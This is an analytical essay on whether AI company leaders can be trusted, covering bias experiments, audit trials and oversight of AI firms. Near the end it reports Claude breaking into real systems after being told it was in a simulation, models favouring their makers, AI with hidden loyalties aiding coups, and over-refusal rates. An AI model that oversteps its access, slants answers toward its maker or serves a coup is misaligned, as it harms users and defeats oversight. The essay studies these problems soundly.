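In January 2023, before Anthropic had released a product, Oliver Habryka objected to its plan. He ran Lightcone, which provided a shared office in Berkeley for people working on dangers from AI, and he was explaining to them why he wanted to close the office. In messages later published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he described Anthropic's plan as basically "we are the good guys". As he saw it, the company would do a lot of research on making AI more capable, gain influence, and then be more careful than everyone else.

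Habryka thought the plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, though he did not call it doomed. He felt only marginally better able to judge their moral character than that of the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed two months earlier amid fraud. FTX's founder had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Anthropic recruited many of its early staff from the same movement. Without trust in its leaders, Habryka wrote, Anthropic was just another player in an arms race. His point was that outsiders can know little about a leader's character. A sincere founder and a fraud can give the same speech, so hearing it barely helps outsiders tell them apart.

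In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), an influential essayist on AI, defends the leaders' sincerity against cynics who think AI companies warn about extinction to promote their products or to win rules that would shut out competitors. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

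This is strong evidence for Alexander's point. Amodei gave the warning in 2013, when he had no company to promote, so he did not invent it to sell shares in 2026. The early warning also suggests that his concern has been constant, though for most of those years he had little power that could have tested it.

But a leader who is right about the danger can still be wrong about his own part in it. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017 and helped found another competitor four years later. He may have been right both times. Trotsky's warning about substitutionism was also sincere and accurate, yet he defended the practice once his own party was in power.

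The more careful critics do not dispute Anthropic's sincerity. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), former employee Ivan Vendrov argues that the company gathers power on condition that it still looks like "the good guys". He says its members want to look good to themselves and to thinkers they admire, and have made serious sacrifices to do so rather than easy gestures to fool people. On this view, Anthropic will behave best where someone whose opinion it values is watching. Similarly, in the coin-flip experiment, people told that they were morally superior improved only the choice that others could see.

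Harsher critics argue that employees at the leading companies mean well, but that whenever safety seriously conflicts with power, the company chooses power and its employees find a reason why this was the responsible thing to do. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over the terms for using Claude is the hardest case for this theory to explain, because Anthropic risked a lot of business by standing firm. If critics reinterpret every such sacrifice as good publicity, no conduct could count against their theory.

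Leslie wonders whether Anthropic's harmony is itself a danger. Amodei believes his own intentions are good, and his employees believe the same of him and of one another. OpenAI's leaders have spent years fighting among themselves, which at least produced written accusations that outsiders can read. The experiments on groupthink found that closeness does not always silence people, but Coxon and Zarkesh both published their criticisms only after deciding to leave.

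Knowing about the danger seems to have affected Anthropic's conduct. Amodei has asked for laws that would bind his own company, and he warns the public about firms like his, which few executives do. Knowing about the danger has less visibly affected his belief that Anthropic makes the world safer, which the warnings should lead him to distrust most.

### How much to hand over to AI

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether people should eventually let AI make some of their decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports that many people at Anthropic expect humanity to hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Amodei said in a February interview that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but he has also said that in many other cases people should stay in charge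 even if they make worse decisions. Mills mentions an old slide about Anthropic's product vision, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Both compete with Anthropic, and some AI leaders privately fear that talk of surrendering decisions to AI will feed a public backlash.

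Supporters of handing decisions over to AI compare it to driving, which they argue people should do much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. The comparison is persuasive where everyone agrees on what counts as success, as with avoiding crashes, but statistics can't settle how a society should divide its income or when it should go to war. Someone has to decide what the AI should aim for in such cases, and the company that trains it decides first. Anthropic does this for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. If its leaders conclude that their AI is benevolent enough to decide for other people, they are also trusting their own judgement about what benevolence is and whether they have built it.

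Even if they had, Popper's complaint that a benevolent dictator takes away people's responsibility for their own affairs would still apply. Amodei comes close to agreeing when he says people should sometimes keep control even if that leads to worse decisions. But if AI companies choose which decisions stay with people, people will control only the ones the companies are willing to leave to them.

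## Trials of ways to correct self-serving judgement

Anthropic's leaders are very good at describing the danger of trusting themselves, but describing it has not visibly lowered their opinion of the company. Trials on other people suggest that this is normal. Mental exercises have corrected some self-serving judgements but not others. External checks have a better record of changing what people do, though not necessarily what they think of themselves.

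### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In experiments that began in 1993, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues had students take the two sides of a lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness had seen. Both sides read the same file, which they knew a judge had also read. They privately guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for as long as they failed to.

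The experiments assigned participants at random to be plaintiffs or defendants, so neither side had a better reason to expect to win. Yet in the first experiment, the plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. The judge awarded $30,560. According to Spamann (2024), Hippel and Hoeppner replicated these experiments in 2019.

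*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that self-serving bias comes from evaluating evidence selectively. In one experiment, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle when they knew their side before reading the case file, but only 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. A company's founders can't use this remedy because they have always known their side.

Warning people about the bias did nothing. They expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune, much like the Stanford students with their bias blind spot. Having people write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff ran the lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. In 23 pairs, both students had to do this exercise first.

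| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These percentages represent nine failures against one, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) reported a later, larger experiment with less encouraging results, in which 468 law students acted as the parties' lawyers. Listing weaknesses removed the bias from predictions of the judge's award. Without a list, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted $8,172 more than the defendant's, and with one, they predicted slightly less. But the gap between the two sides' ideas of a *fair* settlement fell only from $16,351 to $15,684.

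The exercise seems to help people predict what a neutral person will decide, without changing what they themselves think is fair. Asking "Are we benevolent?" is more like asking what is fair than like predicting someone else's decision, so a group might list its faults honestly and at length and still think it deserved the power. It would probably learn more by listing reasons it might break a particular promise and then estimating the chance that it will.

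The exercise may also fail when people care more about the outcome. As Stark and Milyavsky recount, other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases and found no improvement. They suggested that being more invested in a case makes people harder to correct. Experience doesn't seem to help either. A study of about 2,000 civil trials in California found that lawyers often turned down settlement offers better than what they won in court, and that experienced lawyers did so as often as beginners.

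### Imagining oneself as anyone affected

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this into an exercise. In one experiment, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians only by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Some first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people. Others imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which required similar arithmetic but not impartiality. The first group was later more willing to approve of a car that saved the nine.

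A follow-up during the COVID-19 pandemic involved people's own interests more directly. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old rather than to a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Among participants aged 60 or over, 33 percent said yes, compared with 62 percent of those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient. The second figure comes from 37 people, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check, and it falls to 55 percent of 74 people when everyone is included. Participants aged 30 or under gave similar answers either way.

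This result is promising for disputes in which everyone knows the facts and wants a larger share, but it is less useful against selection reasoning. Suppose a member of a powerful group thinks that it has a 90 percent chance of ruling well and its rival a 60 percent chance. If she imagines being a random citizen behind the veil, she will still choose her own group, because her beliefs about her colleagues haven't changed. To correct for this, she would also have to forget which group was hers and compare the two on evidence that a stranger could see.

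UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes an experiment in which stating moral views behind a veil of ignorance made people less selfish but drove their judgements of fairness further apart, because they held different ideals to begin with. Two rival groups could both do the exercise sincerely and end up more convinced that the other was wrong.

### Having to answer to someone

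In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself, can make people think harder or just make them better at excuses. An earlier experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), produced both effects. In it, 325 people wrote down their thoughts on four political issues, including the death penalty. Scorers rated from 1 to 7 how far each person recognised and connected competing considerations.

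Among people who had not yet taken a position, those who expected to defend their views to a stranger of unknown opinions scored 2.05, against 1.56 for those who wrote anonymously. Among people who had already taken a position, expecting to face the stranger lowered the score from 1.64 to 1.39, because they spent their effort on reasons why they had been right. People who had not yet taken a position and knew that their listener was liberal or conservative moved their stated opinions towards the listener's.

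Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when it comes before they feel a need to defend what they have already done. Powerful groups seldom meet these conditions, because they have already announced their aims, hired people to pursue them and learned what their supporters like to hear. In an experiment with advertising staff, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead managers to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than what was most accurate.

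A hostile audience can be worse still. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and their board was sceptical. Public criticism may therefore make a leader more committed to a policy on which he has already staked his reputation, even if the criticism is correct.

In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked 77 students to write and then grade an essay on whether to explore Mars. Students who expected to defend their grades to an expert, an award-winning writer, gave themselves 6.31 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.82 for those who graded anonymously. This was a modest correction of about half a point. Further experiments traced the drop to being identifiable, which made the students expect to be judged and think about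 their weaknesses. The students may have thought less of their essays, or they may just have wanted to avoid looking conceited.

The effect of answering to an audience also depends on what the audience asks about. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers compare holding people to account for how they reach decisions with holding them to account for results. Rules about method can decay into rituals that impress outsiders, while results can be manipulated. For example, managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising earnings, changed the timing of shipments. In a long forecasting tournament described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters who answered for both also did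 better than those who answered only for method. But the answers to the tournament's questions were soon known. If a group promises benefits in thirty years, its critics can judge little except its method until then.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

Disclosing an adviser's bias seems a natural remedy, since people who know about it can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins seen briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

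Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the guesser guessed high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not by the full extra $4, so they guessed higher and earned less than guessers who didn't know. Cain and colleagues thought advisers might exaggerate to offset the expected discount, and might also feel freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

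If the second explanation is right, a leader who warns the public about organisations like his own could feel that he has done his duty. The warning would still inform people, but most would not discount his later claims enough. Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that those who would have to disclose it mostly declined it and gave better advice. A group whose conflict is that it wants to hold the power would have to give up the project to avoid it.

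### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence for outside checks comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there have to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In a two-year trial of 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) left about half of them under the old system, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

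Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported far more truthfully when they were assigned at random and paid by the fund. Plants responded to the new system by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

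The parts of the new system support each other. Suppose a false report is worth $500 to an auditor in future business from a grateful plant, there is a 20 percent chance that someone repeats the measurement, and being caught costs the auditor $1,000. The average penalty for lying is then $200, which is less than the $500 gain, so lying still pays. If the plant can't rehire the auditor, the gain disappears and the same chance of a re-check makes lying a loss. The regulator would otherwise have to re-check more than half of all reports to make lying unprofitable.

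A second trial in Gujarat suggests that finding more violations is not enough to reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2018) arranged for inspectors to visit a random half of 960 plants about twice as often as before. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but it reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, most of which it was already finding. Average pollution barely fell.

### Village roads and town halls

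Olken (2007) studied corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Before work began, some villages learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit them, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. To measure theft without relying on the auditors, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. Knowing that an audit was certain reduced the share of spending that was missing by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 percent.

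About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Officials in these villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to punish. Olken also tested inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This had little effect on average, partly because local elites could dominate the process. Letting the people affected by a decision attend meetings may not be enough.

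Brazil's federal government chose which towns to audit by public lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found 8 percent less corruption in towns that had been audited before than in towns facing their first audit. Earlier audits also raised the chance of later legal action by 20 percent. The researchers estimate that mayors behaved better mainly because they feared legal and other consequences outside elections, and much less because they feared the voters.

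Other trials have had mixed results. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found that when Brazilian officials' annual risk of an audit temporarily rose by about 20 percentage points, the share of irregular purchases fell by about 15 points, but health services did not improve. In Puerto Rico, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) found that audits published before an election reduced corruption at first, but it returned to its usual level by the next round. Audits seem to restrain officials for as long as they expect another audit or prosecution.

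### What makes a checker independent

In the audits that worked, the people being audited did not choose or pay the auditor, and they had something to lose from a bad report. Only the Gujarat trial also regularly checked the auditors' work. It was the only trial where the auditors had been badly compromised beforehand, so it may be where such checks were most needed.

None of these trials varied each condition separately, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in Gujarat came from random assignment and how much from the re-checks. Still, the failures fit the same pattern. The coin-jar advisers faced no penalty for exaggerating, and the extra inspections in Gujarat led to few serious penalties. Accountability experiments made people more self-critical only when they could not tailor their answers to a known audience, and a plant would find it harder to please a randomly assigned auditor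 in advance than one it has hired for years.

Unlike a mental exercise, an imposed check also works whether a person is lying or sincerely mistaken. A plant owner who believes that his factory is clean gets the same reading as one who knows that it isn't. But this works because everyone agrees on how to measure smoke, and investigators can estimate the money missing from a road by digging. They can't measure a group's benevolence this way. Outsiders can check only specific commitments, such as a date for leaving office or a limit on spending, and conduct can easily shift to whatever nobody is measuring, as when officials hire their cousins while auditors check road materials.

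The trials are least informative about the groups that matter most here, because everyone who was checked was subject to a stronger authority. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. The Indonesian and Brazilian governments could send auditors to a village or a town without its leaders' consent, and courts could punish any wrongdoing the auditors found. No experimenter has tested what happens when the audited party can dismiss the auditor, rewrite the law or ignore the court, as the Bolsheviks could by 1918.

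Where no higher authority exists, a check depends on people whose cooperation the group still needs, such as soldiers, staff, suppliers or rivals, to enforce it. They may not use that power as the check's designers intended. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, the staff sided with him. These trials also do not show how a group comes to accept a check that it could refuse, since the factories in Gujarat were audited under a 1996 order of the state's High Court.

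## Checks on AI companies in place or proposed

Unlike the Gujarat factories, which had to accept their auditors, AI companies have designed most of the checks on themselves, chosen who carries them out, and kept some say over whether they continue. Few of these are full outside checks, meaning checks that a company could not remove by itself. How close each one comes depends on who appoints the checkers, who pays them, what they can see, and whether the company can dismiss them.

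### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees hold a special class of stock that earns no money but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so on paper the trustees could have Dario Amodei removed.

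Under the same filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. Outside investors therefore can't force the founders to put profit ahead of safety, but they also can't replace founders who go wrong, which leaves that job to the trustees.

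The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This stops the founders from picking them, but it also makes the trust a self-appointed authority of the kind Madison distrusted. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), describes the trust as of early October, shortly before the public offering. The trust's governing agreement was not public. One of its four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees lacked a majority during those months, though they could have restored it at any time by filling the seat.

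Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some override of this kind is sensible, because trustees can go wrong too. But the trust's security then depends on how hard that supermajority is to assemble, and the founders would start with about half the votes if their votes counted. Legal power may also not be enough. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but he was back five days later.

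### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. OpenAI agreed to these terms in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model. When the terms took effect, all of the foundation's directors except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. To restrain the company, most of the foundation's directors would have to overrule a decision they had helped make as directors of the company.

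The two attorneys general are closer to an outside check than the foundation is. OpenAI does not appoint or pay them and can't dismiss them. They can also go to court to protect charitable assets. However, they have many other duties and depend heavily on OpenAI to tell them what its models can do. Their authority also comes from charity law, so they are better placed to ask whether the foundation received fair value than whether a model is safe.

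### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, had started. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

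Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR raises its own funds, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, meets this standard less clearly. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and an alarming report about a leading model would not help that business. Anthropic acknowledged that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

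METR published a review on 20 October that shows what an outside opinion can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

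Weakness is a less flattering reason than the company's care for concluding that its models are safe. It also stops applying once the models get stronger, whereas models that are safe because the company is careful may stay safe as they improve.

A favourable verdict is also weak evidence unless the reviewers had a good chance of reaching an unfavourable one if the risk was high. As an invented example, suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that the risk is low. Suppose METR would agree with Anthropic that the risk is low in 90 percent of cases where that is true, and in 60 percent of cases where the risk is high, because the available evidence often wouldn't reveal the problem. METR's agreement then raises the reader's confidence only to 86 percent. If better evidence cut the 60 percent to 10, the same agreement would raise it to 97 percent.

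The reviewers in October worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In November METR published two assessments based on much deeper access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

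Giving evaluators deeper access left the public with less of the evidence, probably because the evaluators had seen more secrets. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers still have to take the conclusion on trust, but they now have METR's word for it as well as Anthropic's.

Simply having to prepare material for METR also led Anthropic to examine its own records more closely and find an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems after its testers told it that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a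 set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Can evaluators work without the force of law?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks Anthropic will capture its evaluators (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but rejects his comparison with the supervisors who sit inside banks, because a government that can impose enormous fines puts them there. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator with the same skills, in the same office, earning a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to offend a future employer in the meantime. If the evaluators instead earn as much as the staff, he expects the money to come from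 Anthropic's own investors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar complaint about METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff, and points out that Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has. None of this shows that METR has gone easy on Anthropic, and a captured auditor doesn't usually write "far from adequate". But METR wrote that before its staff had spent much time in Anthropic's offices, and the pressures Karpf describes would take years to have an effect.

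Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Andersen failed even though American law already required companies like Enron to have an outside audit. Enron had chosen the firm and paid it about $52 million in a single year, roughly half of that for work other than auditing. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and barring them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A law that merely required AI companies to hire evaluators could reproduce the problem if the companies still chose and paid them.

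The case for voluntary access is that it comes sooner. METR's team started about a month after Amodei's promise, and few legislatures move that fast. In his November essay, Amodei lists outside testing and embedded evaluators among five principles he wants legislation to include, and he describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise. He and Karpf therefore agree that the checks should be compulsory, but they disagree about whether companies should shape them and about what voluntary checks do in the meantime. Voluntary checks could show lawmakers what kind of access is practical, or lead them to think the problem has been dealt with. A good test of Amodei's intentions would be whether Anthropic supports a law under which someone else picks its evaluators.

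### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

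The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies then agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. They have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

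Each company hires its own auditor, much as factories did under the system that failed in Gujarat, and the auditor reports to part of the company's board. A company could ignore a bad report without breaking the law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions his plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. That board could become a real outside check, depending on who chooses its members and whether it can punish anyone.

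The accord has one advantage over Anthropic's separate promises. If only one company admits auditors, it takes on burdens that its rivals avoid, but if six companies admit them together, each is at less of a disadvantage against the others. The signers also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If they adopt common standards, lawmakers will have something specific to enforce.

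However, companies can weaken a government check before it begins. In June, Trump signed an order for the government to examine powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that he called the arrangement voluntary, and that he had cancelled an earlier signing because he didn't want to endanger America's lead. PPC Land reports that a draft gave officials 90 days for the examination, but the final order gave them 30 after industry objected.

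### Laws that a company cannot repeal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, or make materially false statements about whether they are following their plans. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

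This law fits the definition of an outside check better than anything the companies have volunteered. Voters choose the officials who enforce it, taxpayers pay them, and no company can cancel it. It also penalizes developers for breaking the kind of specific commitment that outsiders can verify, since it is illegal to publish a plan and secretly ignore it.

But the developer writes the plan and can change it later, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, though the company would have had to explain why. The law does not require an outside audit, so the state sees mostly what companies send it. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading, so it would work mainly by embarrassing the company.

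Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a powerful general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still has to find people who understand the models as well as their makers do, and it competes for them with AI companies that pay the salaries that worry Karpf.

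AI companies can ask Congress to override state laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 and also drafted a federal bill that would have replaced many state rules. Mowshowitz judged the leaked draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

### Measures against a seizure of power

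Most of these checks are meant to catch accidents and outsiders' dangerous uses of AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about the people in charge, and argues that a small group, such as a company's leaders or a few officials, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Such a group has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, many of whom might refuse to help. AI systems could do their work, and might be loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. The group might also keep the most capable systems for itself.

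Under one set of proposals, companies and governments would agree on rules against using AI to help with a coup and build those rules into AI systems. Independent experts would examine models for hidden loyalties. Companies would be more open about what their systems can do and how they use them, and no small group would have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Accepting such measures would be real evidence of a group's good intentions, as would giving outsiders the power to dismiss it. But if more people can use the strongest systems, more people can misuse or steal them, and a company that has to explain its internal work may lose secrets to competitors. An honest group could object on those grounds, but it could usually address those risks by giving a few outsiders access under strict security, so refusing everyone would be harder to justify.

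### Rules inside the models

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic already instructs the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company wants Claude to be able to refuse such a request, as a soldier or an official might refuse an order.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help users who want to shift power. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests in settings that ranged from workplaces to governments. It also included 192 requests that shifted nobody's power but models might refuse for other reasons. An AI judge counted a response as a refusal only if it gave no significant help.

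| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something unrelated to power that models may refuse | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of power shift. The refusal rate also rose with the number of people who stood to lose, from 13.8 percent when the target was one person to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. A rule against concentrating power should produce roughly this pattern. But the models still gave some help with most requests to take power from a society. The requests did not specify any means, and many may have been legitimate, since people can win an election or outcompete a dominant firm, so a perfect model would not refuse them all.

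Models differed far more than these averages suggest. The most compliant refused about 1 percent of all requests, and the strictest about 35 percent. Models that often refused power grabs also tended to refuse the unrelated requests, so a high refusal rate may reflect general caution more than concern about power. Within each of the three kinds of request, refusals did not detectably differ between newcomers and already dominant users, although pooling the three kinds showed a modest rise in refusals for more powerful users. A rule meant to stop powerful people from gaining more power should depend more heavily on how much power the user already has. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have changed some answers. They also did not test how Claude would respond to an order from Anthropic's leaders.

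Finke and Casper (2026) came closer to that question in *Corporate Loyalty* by testing whether models favour their makers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them in 25 different ways, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek gave more favourable answers about their own makers' controversies than about other companies'. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. One Claude model advised "Keep your subscription" when asked how to respond to a story about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem.

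The bias was modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 means praising only one's maker, though no usable model could get near 1. Nobody would notice the bias from a single answer. Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended it, caused it by accident, or did neither. But Anthropic says in its constitution that it doesn't want Claude "to privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users, so either the training fell short of that rule or it also taught the model something else. The result also complicates using a model to check its own maker. In Anthropic's search for further break-ins, for example, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. The bias may not carry over to that task, since spotting a break-in is more factual than judging a news story, but an outside evaluator would want to repeat part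 of the search with a different company's model.

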